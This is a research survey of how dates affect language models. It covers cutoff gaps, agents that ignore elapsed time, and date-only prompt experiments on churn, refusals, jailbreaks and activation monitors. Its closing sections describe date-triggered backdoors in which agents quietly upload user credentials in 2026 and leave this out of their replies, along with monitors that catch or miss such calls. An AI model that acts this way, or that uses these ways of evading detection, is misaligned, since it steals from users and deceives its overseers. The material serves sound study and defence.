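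### Why the effective cutoff can be years before the stated one

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, contrasted the knowledge cutoff that a developer states with the *effective cutoff*, the date of the version of a source that best matches what the model learned. They took 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles, collected each one as it stood every month from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured several models' *perplexity* on every version. Perplexity is a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of n words (strictly, word fragments), it is

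perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log P(word i | the words before it))

Perplexity is low for text that resembles the training data, so the month with the lowest average perplexity is the effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

Pythia and two other models were trained on the Pile, a public collection of text that includes a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia, and their effective cutoff was also March 2020. The RedPajama model's training data included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, but the model best matched versions of the articles from mid-2019.

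The main reason is that a web crawl made in 2023 also picks up old pages, including outdated copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023. Software meant to remove duplicates missed many copies, including some that differed only in spacing. The Pile avoided the problem because it contained relatively little crawled text and its makers had included the March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times.

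The gap appears mainly in text that people keep revising. For *New York Times* articles, dated by publication, the effective cutoff matched the stated one. A model's training data can therefore include news reports of an event but mostly older versions of the encyclopedia article on the same subject.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar bias in models' answers. They built 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2 has a cutoff of September 2022, but its answers best matched the correct answers for 2019. Its largest version scored 17.2 out of 100 for word overlap with the correct answers for 2022.

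| Llama 2 70B | Score against 2022 answers |
|---|---|
| No date | 17.2 |
| Prompt with the year 2022 and five solved questions | 27.4 |
| Further training on 2022 answers, no date in the prompt | 27.9 |

The further training used different questions from the test, and the gain was no larger for test questions that resembled the training ones, so the training probably brought out facts that the model had already learned. But the scores remained low, and the model did better when trained to answer as of 2019 than as of 2022. Zhao and colleagues think the training data contained too little about the most recent facts. People keep writing about a year long after it ends, so training data will usually contain the least about the last months before a cutoff.

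### Stated and measured cutoffs in newer models

Newer models show similar gaps. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares the developer's stated cutoff with the cutoff date the model gives and with a measured cutoff. It finds two boundaries for some models.

| Model | Developer's date | Model's own answer | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March and June 2024 |
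| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | October 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | April 2025 | February 2023 and January 2025 |

All five models gave a cutoff date 3 to 34 months earlier than the one their developer gave, so asking a model for its cutoff is a poor way to find it. An agent that relies on its own answer could also misjudge which events it needs to look up.

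The measured cutoff can also be later than the stated one, as with Grok 4. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past its official cutoff. *Re-Search* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's documentation for V4-Flash puts the end of some of its data at about May 2025, while an outside audit estimated July. Some developers publish no cutoff date, and *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) found none for DeepSeek-V3.2.

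Even official cutoff dates can mean different things. *Re-Search* lists July 2025 as the cutoff for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though Anthropic considered the model's knowledge reliable only up to January of that year. Both dates can be right if the training data end in July but contain little about the last six months.

### How accuracy falls after the cutoff

In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) tracked the decline month by month. They had GPT models turn news articles from January 2020 to December 2024 into 31,510 questions about what would happen by the date of the article. A model may have read the answer in training if that date is before its cutoff, but has to predict it if the date is later. Over that period, average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true-or-false questions and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple-choice questions.

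Those falls cover all five years, including the time before each model's cutoff, so the average change per year before and after the cutoff shows its effect more clearly.

| Model | True/false, before | True/false, after | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −4.8% | −12.4% | −6.3% | −11.8% |
| GPT-4 | −5.8% | −2.0% | −4.2% | −18.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | −4.3% | −3.4% | +0.1% | −0.3% |
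| Llama 3 8B | −2.0% | −6.5% | −2.2% | −1.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | −1.4% | −3.7% | −4.5% | −4.1% |

Accuracy fell faster after the cutoff in six of the ten comparisons and more slowly in the other four. The effect is clearest in the two largest models, but the result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is based on only eight months of questions.

It is also hard to tell whether accuracy fell because the models were outdated or because the questions got harder. Accuracy began to fall faster around September 2021 in all the models, whatever their cutoff. Dai and colleagues suggest this is because training data contain more text from before that date, but a change in the news or in the questions could have had the same effect. Most models declined even when they could read the article containing the answer, although their accuracy then came close to 90%. Missing facts can't explain that decline. The researchers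 attribute it to outdated internal representations, but harder questions could also explain it.

*TiEBe* (2025) tested recall, which avoids the difficulty of prediction, by asking models about notable world events. Accuracy dropped markedly for events from 2023 to 2025, close to the models' cutoffs, and most models also refused more of these questions. A refusal is less dangerous than a confident wrong answer, especially when an agent would act on the answer.

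### Agents that ignore the time between messages

A model can be out of date within a single conversation. Suppose an agent looks up a share price in the morning and the user asks for the price again in the afternoon. The morning price is still in the agent's input, so the agent has to decide whether to repeat the search.

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested such decisions with 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios, ranging from archives that hardly change to stock markets. Each conversation had three versions, with a short, medium or long gap before the last question. At least five people judged whether the agent should use a tool again or answer from what it had. The researchers kept the 3,016 cases, out of 5,592, in which people were confident about the right choice, and scored each model as

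½ × (share of "use the tool" cases where it did + share of "answer directly" cases where it didn't)

A model that guesses scores 50%. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just over 55%, which is unsurprising because nothing in the input gave the length of the gap. Even with a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%.

With timestamps, most models used tools more often, whether or not people thought a tool was needed. They also used tools more in longer conversations, as if the number of messages were a measure of time. The open Qwen3 models write out their reasoning before answering, and fewer than 4% of these reasoning texts contained a timestamp.

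A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably, but helped few of the others. Further training produced large gains in small open models, so the failure seems to come from how developers train models rather than a limit on what they can learn. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

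Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoState*, trained a small model to choose between actions such as using stored data and fetching it again. It chose correctly in 98.9% of cases when the prompt included the elapsed time. Another version received the time as a number outside the text, so a user's message could contradict the number but not change it.

| Time that the second version received | Correct choices |
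|---|---|
| Correct | 93.1% |
| None | 55.1% |
| Shuffled between questions | 33.2% |

A wrong time did more harm than no time. Training agents to use the clock will make them better at noticing stale information but also more dependent on the clock being right. If a network's time servers all send a false date, as Telstra's did, agents that use the date may all discard good data or trust stale data, while agents that ignore it may be unaffected. For simple checks, such as whether a stored file has expired, Siavoshian and colleagues recommend ordinary code over a language model.

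### One cutoff for every instance

All instances of a release have the same cutoff, so the information in their weights ages at the same pace. Suppose that 1% of the facts a model has learned change each month, independently of one another (the rate is invented). After m months,

share of facts out of date = 1 − 0.99ᵐ

which is 11% after one year and 21% after two. This growth is gradual, and there is no single day on which instances start to fail. But the outdated facts are the same in every instance, so a news event that sends many users to one subject can bring out the same error everywhere.

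Using several models helps only with changes that fall between their cutoffs. Friedrich Merz became German chancellor in May 2025. According to the dates in *Re-Search*, Gemma 4's training data end in January 2025 and GPT-5.4's in August 2025, so only GPT-5.4 could have learned this in training. Both models depend on their input for anything that happened in 2026.

From a stated date, a model can infer that its information is old. The date can also prompt it to use newer facts that it has learned but does not use by default, but it can't supply facts missing from the weights. A search can supply those if the agent decides to search and finds recent pages. The chatbots that denied Nicolás Maduro's capture did so even though they could search the web. Old pages can even make answers worse. Dai and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B sometimes did worse with articles from before its cutoff than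 with no articles.

Developers can also write important news into the system prompt. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* cites a report that the prompt for Anthropic's Claude app named Donald Trump as president and gave the date of his inauguration, which was after the model's cutoff. A line like this can correct an error in every instance that uses the prompt, but a mistake in the line would also reach all of them.

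## Experiments that change only the date in a model's prompt

A date in the system prompt also reaches instances whose tasks have nothing to do with time, and it can still change what they write. Many people first met this idea in December 2023, when users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy and was refusing to finish tasks. Some guessed that the model had learned from human writing that people work less in December. OpenAI replied that the change "certainly isn't intentional", according to Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?*

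### The December 2023 test

Rob Lynch tested the idea on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo by repeatedly giving it the same programming task, with a system prompt that set the date in either May or December. Willison (2023) reprints his results. The 477 answers for May had an average length of 4,298 (presumably in characters), and the 477 for December averaged 4,086, about 5% less. According to Lynch's t-test, a gap this large would occur less than once in four million repeats of the experiment if the date made no difference.

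Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, objected that the t-test was invalid because the answer lengths aren't normally distributed. DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* reports that he found no significant difference with a more suitable test. CIO Dive reported that some other users also had trouble reproducing the result.

Neither test settled the matter. Arawjo's objection is weaker than it sounds, because the average of several hundred answers is close to normally distributed even when the individual lengths are not. But a repeat that fails to find the difference is only weak evidence against it unless the repeat was large enough. Lynch's figures imply that a repeat would need roughly 140 answers per date to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the size he found.

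Even a reliable difference in length would not have shown a winter slump, because any two prompts with different wording may produce answers of slightly different length. Lynch compared only two prompts on one task. To show a seasonal effect, he would have needed to test many dates across the year on more than one task. Length is also a poor measure of effort, since shorter code can be just as good.

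Watching a live service from month to month can't settle the question either. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave one fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics task ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. Its average score followed daily and weekly cycles, which accounted for about 20% of the variance. A date in the prompt can't explain differences within a single day. Tschisgale and Wulff suspect that server load is the cause, because a provider may save computing power at busy times in ways that make answers worse. Server load could also cause a drop in December.

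### Six models and nine dates

Zahran and colleagues avoided these problems by running openly available models themselves and changing only the date. They used *greedy decoding*, in which the model always picks the most probable next word. When they reran a test under the same date, every answer was identical.

The six models had between 3 and 24 billion weights. The researchers tested each on 96 items from each of four tests: MMLU (multiple-choice questions, here from four subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics), IFEval (instructions that a program can check, such as "use no commas") and HumanEval (short programs in Python). They ran every test under a baseline date in summer 2026 and eight random dates from 2024 to 2026, which gives 36 pairs of dates. They call dates in this period plausible because someone could have run these models then.

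For each pair they calculated the *churn*, the share of items that switch between correct and incorrect. If a items are correct only under one date and b only under the other, then

churn = (a + b) ÷ 96
change in score = |a − b| ÷ 96

Across the 24 combinations of model and test, the median churn was 6.6%, while the median change in score was 2.3 percentage points. Moving the date forward by one day gave a median churn of 4.3%.

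| Model | Churn, two plausible dates | Churn, consecutive days | Churn, same date but different batch size | Answers with any change in text, two plausible dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.0% | 4.2% | 5.5% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.3% | 3.6% | 4.7% | 68% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 15.9% | 16.0% | 16.4% | 68% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 5.9% | 6.1% | 4.9% | 69% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.7% | 2.7% | 2.9% | 38% |
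| gpt-oss-20b | 9.5% | 8.9% | 8.6% | 81% |

One question was to solve x² + 1 = 0 in an arithmetic that has only the numbers 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0. When the date in the prompt was 10 February 2025, Llama 3.2 calculated 1² + 1 = 2, failed to treat the 2 as 0, and answered that there was no solution. When the date was 12 February, it got 0 and gave the right answer.

The date is irrelevant to that question, but every word of the input slightly changes the probabilities of the words that follow. If two candidates for the next word are nearly tied, a tiny change can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer then builds on a different word. The batch-size column supports this explanation. *Batch size* is the number of requests that the hardware processes together, and changing it alters the rounding in the model's arithmetic but not the prompt. Changing the batch size caused about as much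 churn as a new day did (a median of 4.2%).

Many of the changes in text went beyond swapping a few synonyms. When a model's answers to an IFEval prompt differed between plausible dates, GPT-5.4, acting as judge, picked a winner 61% to 73% of the time. It might well pick a winner as often between two random answers written under the same date, so these rates don't show that one date is better than another.

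### Why most of the flips cancel

SmolLM3's results on HumanEval show how a score can hide churn. On average 20.5% of the 96 items flipped between two dates, while the score moved by 3.5 points:

a + b = 20.5% of 96 ≈ 19.7 items
|a − b| = 3.5% of 96 ≈ 3.4 items

So about 11.5 items flipped in one direction and 8.2 in the other. Roughly 16 of the 20 flips cancelled out, and the score changed by three or four items.

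This is about what coin tosses would give. If each of 20 flipping items were equally likely to go either way, the expected difference between the two directions would be

√(2 × 20 ÷ π) ≈ 3.6 items

which is very close to the measured 3.4. The new date seems to reshuffle which problems the model solves without making it better or worse at solving them.

A change can therefore reach all instances at once without pushing them all the same way. Suppose 10,000 instances are each working on a different question when the date in all their prompts changes at midnight, so that reach is 100% (the numbers are invented, apart from the churn). With a churn of 4.3%, about 430 answers differ from what they would have been a minute earlier, but about half of these change from right to wrong and the other half from wrong to right. The total number of errors hardly changes, and an operator who watches only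 that total would notice nothing.

The changes cancel out only because the instances have different tasks. If all 10,000 had the same question and used greedy decoding, they would share one answer before midnight and one answer, possibly different, after it. They would have about a 4.3% chance of all switching together, and a roughly 2% chance of all switching to a wrong answer. A fleet that sends the same request to many instances is therefore more exposed to a simultaneous switch than a fleet with varied work.

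Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable word, exaggerates the danger, though. If the right word has a probability of 51% on Monday and 49% on Tuesday, and a wrong word has the rest, a greedy model goes from always right to always wrong. Many deployed models choose their words partly at random, so they would give a mixture of right and wrong answers on both days.

### Larger models and every day of 2024

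Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on nine models, the largest with 120 billion weights, and published it in *Dating the Model* two months before the study by Zahran and colleagues. They put every date of 2024 into the system prompt in turn. The gap between scores on the best and worst dates averaged 2.5 points on three multiple-choice tests, 4.8 on HumanEval and 7.8 on GSM8K, where it reached 14.4 for gpt-oss-120b.

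These gaps look larger than the 2.3 points above mainly because they compare the best and worst of 366 days. If scores vary at random around an average, those two days will be about five times as far apart as two typical days. Still, the larger models clearly varied too, and gpt-oss-120b varied more than its 20-billion-parameter version on most of the tests.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then looked for dates that raise or lower scores across models and tests. They compared pairs of models on the same multiple-choice test and checked whether a date moved both scores to the same side of their yearly averages. It did so 51% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The figure was also 51% when they compared one model's scores on two different tests. A date that lowers one model's score is therefore about as likely to raise another's as to lower it, so on ordinary questions the date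 doesn't cause models to fail together.

The answers that changed with the date were mostly ones the model had been unsure about. Llama 3.1 8B gave its chosen answer an average probability of 84% on questions where the date never changed the answer and 42% where it did. Gemma 3 4B was an exception, at 89% even for the answers that changed, so an operator can't rely on a model's confidence to find every answer that depends on the date. Asking Llama 3.1 to reason step by step made its scores more sensitive to the date, probably because a longer answer has more points at which a small change can reverse a close choice.

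Rewording the system prompt changed the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU by as much as changing the date did, and shuffling the answer options changed it by nearly as much. With no date in the prompt, each model's score fell within the range it had covered over the year. Unlike the wording and the order of the options, the date changes every day on its own.

The researchers also tested a commercial model, GPT-5.1, from 3 to 9 December 2025. Its score on GPQA, a set of 198 hard science questions, varied by up to 4 points, or about eight questions. Repeating each test under the same date gave the same score. This suggests that the date caused the variation, although OpenAI could have changed something else on its servers between days.

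#### Do models react to the month?

Zahran and colleagues did find a trace of what Lynch was looking for. They took all 1,096 dates from 2024 to 2026 and measured how far each one moved a model's output from the baseline. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ P(w) × log(P(w) ÷ Q(w))

where P(w) is the probability of the next word w under the baseline date and Q(w) its probability under the other date. It is zero if the date makes no difference.

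For the two Llama models, the month explained 41% to 63% of the variation in the logarithm of this measure. January dates moved the output of Llama 3.2 five times as far as its median date did, and December dates about twice as far. The year mattered most for Mistral and gpt-oss, and no part of the date stood out for SmolLM3.

The changes in output don't show that the models became lazier, however, because none of the plausible dates the researchers scored caused a statistically significant loss of accuracy in any model. The pattern may also have a cause other than winter. January is as far as a month can be from the July baseline, and both winter months are next to the December 2023 cutoff that Llama's template prints. Separating these explanations would require a second baseline in another season.

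### Searched dates that made Llama models refuse

To look for worse cases, Zahran and colleagues let the year run from 0000 to 9999. Including impossible dates such as 31 February, this gives about 3.7 million dates. That was too many to test each one, so they used a search method that estimates from the model's internal calculations which dates would change its output most, then tests those. The search used separate practice prompts, so the 96 test items did not influence the choice of date.

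Only the two Llama models lost accuracy by a statistically significant amount. The table gives the largest such loss for each model and test.

| Model and test | Date | Score lost | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 17 January 3846 | 36.5 points | 36 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 1 May 1342 | 28.1 points | 29 | 2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, IFEval | 28 September 1963 | 20.8 points | 24 | 4 |
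| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 25 February 1941 | 18.8 points | 19 | 1 |

Unlike with the plausible dates, nearly all the flips in the last two columns go from right to wrong, so they add up instead of cancelling.

Most of the new errors were refusals. With the date set to the year 3846, 33 of Llama 3.1's 36 new errors contained typical phrases of refusal or doubt about the date. The models still had their knowledge. With the date set to 1941, Llama 3.2's MMLU score fell by 18.8 points when it wrote a reply, but by 5.2 points when the researchers had it choose an answer letter directly.

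Among the other four models, the largest loss was 15.6 points, for gpt-oss on IFEval with a date in 2016, mostly because the model got stuck in loops and never reached an answer. The loss was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

#### The part played by the cutoff line

Both Llama templates print a knowledge cutoff of December 2023 just above the date, so setting the date to 1941 puts the cutoff 82 years in the future. Zahran and colleagues edited the cutoff line for Llama 3.2 to test whether this contradiction caused the refusals.

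| Cutoff line | Loss on MMLU, date in 1941 | Loss on IFEval, date in 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 (original) | 18.8 points | 20.8 points |
| Moved to 1900 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| Moved to 3000 | 7.3 | 12.5 |
| Deleted | 7.3 | 3.1 |

Moving the cutoff to 1900 removes the contradiction and most of the loss. A cutoff in 3000 keeps the contradiction, but the loss still falls by 40% to 61%. The other four models' templates also print a cutoff, but those models didn't start refusing test questions when the date came before it. The cutoff line contributes to the problem in Llama 3.2 but doesn't fully explain it.

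The exact day can matter more than the year. Llama 3.1's MMLU score fell by 36.5 points when the prompt gave the date as 17 January 3846, but rose by one point when the date was 14 July of the same year. When the researchers kept 14 July and varied only the year, the model's score never fell by more than 5.2 points on MMLU or GSM8K. Testing only 14 July in each year would therefore have missed the 36.5-point drop.

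No working clock will show 1342 or 3846. Broken clocks often reset to 1 January of 1970 or 2000, but those two dates had about the same effect as random ones. The 2038 clock overflow is more worrying because it can set a clock to 13 December 1901. No one has measured performance with that date, but Llama 3.2 lost between 5 and 21 points on IFEval in every year tested from 1800 to 1990, always with the day set to 14 July. If many devices with overflowed clocks passed their date to this model, many of its instances might begin refusing work in the same second, though probably few devices that old will be using a language model.

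The date also enters training when developers format their examples with a chat template. Zahran and colleagues gave five models the same 64 examples under different dates and compared the direction in which training would first push the weights. They measured similarity by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. For Llama 3.2, the cosine with the baseline was 0.19 under a date found by search and averaged 0.67 under random dates. They detected no difference in how the trained models behaved, but their check was too small to rule one out.

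### Jailbreaks, refusals and monitors

Wrong answers to quiz questions are a mild kind of failure, so the researchers also tested three things connected with safety.

They began with 786 *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to make a model give harmful answers that it would normally refuse. All had worked on Llama 3.2 with the date 26 April 2026, and all worked again with that date. Under the baseline and each of eight random plausible dates, between 68% and 85% still worked. About 54% failed on at least one of the eight random dates, but only 2.5% failed on all eight. For one type of attack, the share that worked fell to 1% with the date 28 September 1963.

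The 786 prompts were in the collection because they had succeeded on one particular date, so changing the date could only turn successes into failures. Some attacks that failed in April would presumably have succeeded on another date, but the researchers did not rerun those. The results therefore don't show that a new date makes the model safer, and an attacker who can retry on another day may benefit from this variation.

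The second test used 100 harmless questions that sound dangerous and 100 dangerous questions, all from a collection called XSTest. No plausible date significantly changed how often any of the six models refused the harmless questions. With dates outside 2024–2026, Llama 3.1's refusal rate on those questions rose from 9% to as much as 31%, and Llama 3.2's from 6% to 22%.

The results for the dangerous questions are more relevant to whether a date could release harmful behaviour. Under the main method of classifying refusals, no date significantly changed how often any model refused these questions, and no model's refusal rate fell by more than 6 points. Under a cruder method that searches for typical refusal phrases, Mistral's rate fell from 83% to 73% on dates in 1941 and 1963. The test used only 100 questions, so it could also have missed small changes.

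Lastly, they tested *activation monitors*, small programs that read a model's internal values and flag harmful requests. They trained monitors for Llama 3.2 with one date in the prompt and set them to raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless prompts. When the date was changed to 28 September 1963, the monitors flagged 10% to 12% of harmless prompts. With the plausible dates that moved the model's output most, in mid-December and mid-January, the monitors flagged less often. One type missed 3.7% to 4.4% of harmful prompts, up from 2.4%, although it still caught nearly all the jailbreaks.

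If a company uses one monitor with one threshold for all its instances, the effect doesn't cancel out across them, because the monitor misses slightly more prompts everywhere on the same day. The increase was small, from about 8 missed prompts in 346 to about 14. It was measured in one small model, and the researchers chose which range of layers to report after seeing the results.

None of these tests gave a model tools, credentials or anything it could damage. They measured only what the models wrote, so they can't be used to estimate how many failures would become harmful actions. Nobody had trained the models to react to a date either, as someone building a backdoor would.

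### Which instances receive a new date

The experiments put each date into the prompt, but in ordinary use some instances' prompts contain a fixed date or no date at all. Llama 3.1's template prints a fixed date by default, and operators can remove the date from Granite's and Mistral's templates. SmolLM3's template also omits the date if the operator's system message contains a certain command. A date trigger could therefore reach anywhere from none to all of these models' instances, depending on how operators set them up.

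A model can still receive the date when its template omits it. Qwen3's default template has no date, but when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues sent the model an empty system prompt through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, it answered with the current date, 10 July 2026. Some provider along the way must have added it. GPT-5.1 also gave the date, although the researchers had not supplied it. A hidden addition like this can reach instances of every model behind the same service.

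People who test models have mostly overlooked the date as well. Zahran and colleagues found that none of eleven widely used testing programs and leaderboards fixes the date by default. They also read 16 published papers whose experiments used models with a template that inserts the date. Thirteen of the papers named the type of graphics processor, but none gave the date in the prompt. Without it, nobody can tell whether a difference between two published results came from the model or from a change of date.

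## Experiments that train a date into a model as a trigger

In models that nobody has tampered with, a new date improves some answers and worsens others, and the changes mostly cancel out. An attacker who trains in a backdoor chooses both the date and the action, so every instance that reacts does the same thing.

### Why a date suits a backdoor

Many backdoors respond to a rare word or an odd phrase, which someone has to put into the model's input. When the trigger is a date, the software around the model often supplies it, so the attacker doesn't have to send anything or even know who is running the model. A date is also ordinary text that many tasks need, so developers have no reason to filter it out.

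Tests with the current date can't reveal what a model will do on a later one. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) begins with an imagined agent that passes every relevant evaluation, then gives away its user's credentials when "2027-01-01" appears in the terminal. The paper's experiments use ordinary strings such as "credit card" as triggers.

A date has drawbacks for an attacker too. The attacker can't make the backdoor activate earlier or cancel it without controlling the victims' clocks. If operators replace the model before the date arrives, the backdoor never activates. A year is also much easier for a tester to guess than a secret phrase.

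### An agent that behaves normally until 2026

*Sleeper Cell* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, March 2026) describes a time-dependent backdoor in agents that use tools. The same four researchers followed it in September with *SilentCall*, which measures how reliably such a backdoor works and how well defenders can find it.

The researchers trained two of Alibaba's open Qwen3 models, with about 4 and 8 billion weights, to carry out software-engineering requests by issuing commands to a computer. When the system prompt gives a year before 2026, the agent issues the command the task needs. When it gives 2026, the agent also issues a second command, which uploads the user's credentials to an outside address. The address doesn't exist, and the researchers ran nothing against a real system.

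The test used 1,000 requests, each given once with an earlier year and once with 2026. Each model had three backdoored versions, each trained with a different method. The comparison models were trained on the same conversations without the *poisoned* examples, which pair 2026 with the upload.

| Model | Upload when the year is 2026 | Upload in earlier years | Correct command in earlier years |
|---|---|---|---|
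| Qwen3-4B, backdoored | 99.6–99.7% | 0.0–0.3% | 88.0–88.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, comparison | 0% | 0% | 87.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, backdoored | 99.7–99.9% | 0.3–0.6% | 89.0–89.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, comparison | 0% | 0% | 87.5% |

These figures are for greedy decoding. None of the replies to the user mentioned the upload. This omission came from training. When the researchers placed the same command and its result in the conversation, the original model mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its replies. In 95% to 97% of cases, the upload accompanied the command the user needed. Someone who reads only the agent's summary would therefore see the requested work but not the upload.

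The comparison models confirm that the poisoned examples caused the uploads. The experiment shows that a small model can learn a rule that depends on the year and follow it almost every time. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces such rules. For that to happen by accident, the training data would probably have to pair one year with one harmful action many times, which seems unlikely. However, the comparison models are only weak evidence against such accidents, because the researchers checked them for a single command that never appeared in their training data.

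#### Randomness does not break up the response

Instances of an ordinary model can respond differently to the same trigger partly because operators let the software choose words at random. They control the amount of randomness with a number called the *temperature*, T. If z(w) is the score a model gives to a possible next word w, the software picks that word with probability

P(w) = exp(z(w) ÷ T) ÷ Σ exp(z(v) ÷ T)

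where the sum covers every possible word v. As T approaches zero, this becomes greedy decoding. At T = 1 the software uses the model's own probabilities, and higher values give unlikely words more of a chance.

At every temperature tested up to 1.2, all six backdoored models still attempted the upload on at least 96% of requests dated 2026.

Suppose 10,000 of these agents receive the real date and each handles one request on 1 January 2026. At the lowest measured rate, 99.6%, about 9,960 would attempt the upload that day. An agent acts only when it has a request, so the attempts wouldn't all come at midnight. Agents running scheduled overnight jobs would act first, and those that office staff use might not act until after the holiday.

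Whether an attempt becomes a theft depends on the harness. The faulty output is already a command, so h in the earlier formula, the share of failures that lead to a harmful action, could be close to 1 if the harness runs commands without user approval. Pallakonda and colleagues expect users to check each command at first and switch to automatic approval once the agent has proved reliable. If the backdoor's trigger date is distant, users have plenty of time to make that switch before it activates.

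The number of affected instances depends on how widely people copy the model. Many people who run models locally use compressed versions prepared by someone other than the original developer. Whoever prepares a popular version could add a backdoor to it, even if the original has none.

### Which dates would set it off

Pallakonda and colleagues write that the agent changes once the date "reaches" a chosen year, which suggests that it would also act in 2027. But they compared 2026 only with 2018, 2020, 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. They report no results for later years or for prompts without a date, so their findings fit at least three different rules for when the agent changes.

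| Rule the model may have learned | 2021 | 2026 | 2027 | No date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload if the year is 2026 | no | yes | no | probably not |
| Upload if the year is 2026 or later | no | yes | yes | depends on the year the model assumes |
| Upload unless the year is one of the six earlier ones | yes | yes | yes | possibly |

These differences affect how many instances would act together. Under the first rule, an agent that is unused throughout 2026 never acts, while under the second it acts whenever someone next uses it. Under the third, agents without a date might attempt the upload from their first day in service, which would spread the attempts out and give someone a chance to notice before the chosen year. An instance whose template always prints a date in July 2024, as Llama 3.1's does by default, would not act under any of the three rules.

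Prompts without a date may be common, because Qwen3's default template doesn't include one. The two versions of each test request differed only in the year in the system prompt, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agent would react the same way to a 2026 date in a file or an email.

### Why unbalanced training data causes leaks

A date backdoor *leaks* if it acts before its date. To see what controls leaking, Pallakonda and colleagues trained the smaller model 161 times with different numbers of ordinary and poisoned examples. In 63 runs, the model learned to upload the credentials on at least 90% of requests dated 2026.

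Of those 63 models, 36 were trained on at least as many ordinary examples as poisoned ones, and 31 of these uploaded credentials on no more than 2% of requests from earlier years. Of the 27 models trained on more poisoned examples than ordinary ones, only 7 stayed at or below 2%. With the smallest set of ordinary examples, the median model uploaded credentials on 94% of requests from earlier years.

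A model has to learn both to add the upload and to check the year first. Only the ordinary examples, which pair an earlier year with no upload, teach it to leave the upload out. If two thirds of the examples are poisoned, a model that always adds the upload is right about it two thirds of the time, so training does less to teach it to check the year.

Adding more ordinary data did not prevent the backdoor from forming, because that depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the total. So a company that mixes a poisoned dataset with plenty of clean data doesn't weaken the backdoor, and may even make it harder to detect.

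Small leaks add up across many instances. If agents with a 0.3% leak rate handle 10,000 requests a day, about 30 of those requests produce an upload attempt every day, perhaps years before the chosen date. A tester who reads the commands from 1,000 ordinary requests would see at least one attempt with probability

1 − (1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

An attacker who wants a large simultaneous effect therefore risks early discovery, at least if somebody reads the commands as well as the replies. Under greedy decoding, one of the six main versions uploaded nothing in 1,000 requests from earlier years, but it did upload at higher temperatures.

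Zeng and colleagues observed no leaks in tests of backdoors they built by changing fewer than ten *neurons*, the small units that make up a model's layers. With the trigger present, one model with 8 billion weights produced the harmful command in at least 98.8% of test cases. A model with 27 billion weights did so in 51% or 84%, depending on how much data the researchers used.

Their results also point to a limit on simultaneous action. Each harness accepts commands only in its own exact format. When they moved a backdoored model to an agent format they had not used in preparing it, the model produced the exact command 40% of the time. Even if instances of one backdoored model received the same trigger at the same moment, many might do nothing because their harnesses couldn't parse the command.

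### Four attempts to detect SilentCall

#### Watching the commands

Pallakonda and colleagues had the most success with a monitor that checks each tool call before it runs. A small classifier labels the call safe, warning or critical. Critical calls go to a second language model, which checks the conversation to determine whether the user's request justifies the call. They tested the monitor on 3,181 malicious calls and 6,826 legitimate ones.

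| Monitor | Malicious calls caught | Legitimate calls flagged | Average delay per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-2B as judge | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| With gpt-5-nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-0.8B as judge | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

The researchers recommend the second setup because it needs no outside service and is much faster than the third. An operator whose agents make 100,000 legitimate calls a day would still get about 1,730 false alarms. The smallest judge approved two malicious calls that the classifier had correctly flagged. In both conversations the user had been asking about credentials for the same cloud storage service, so the theft resembled the task.

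All 3,181 malicious calls contained the same command, so the perfect score shows that the monitor can recognise one theft in many different conversations, but not that it can recognise many kinds of attack. The classifier had never seen this command, but its training rules explicitly classify credential theft as critical.

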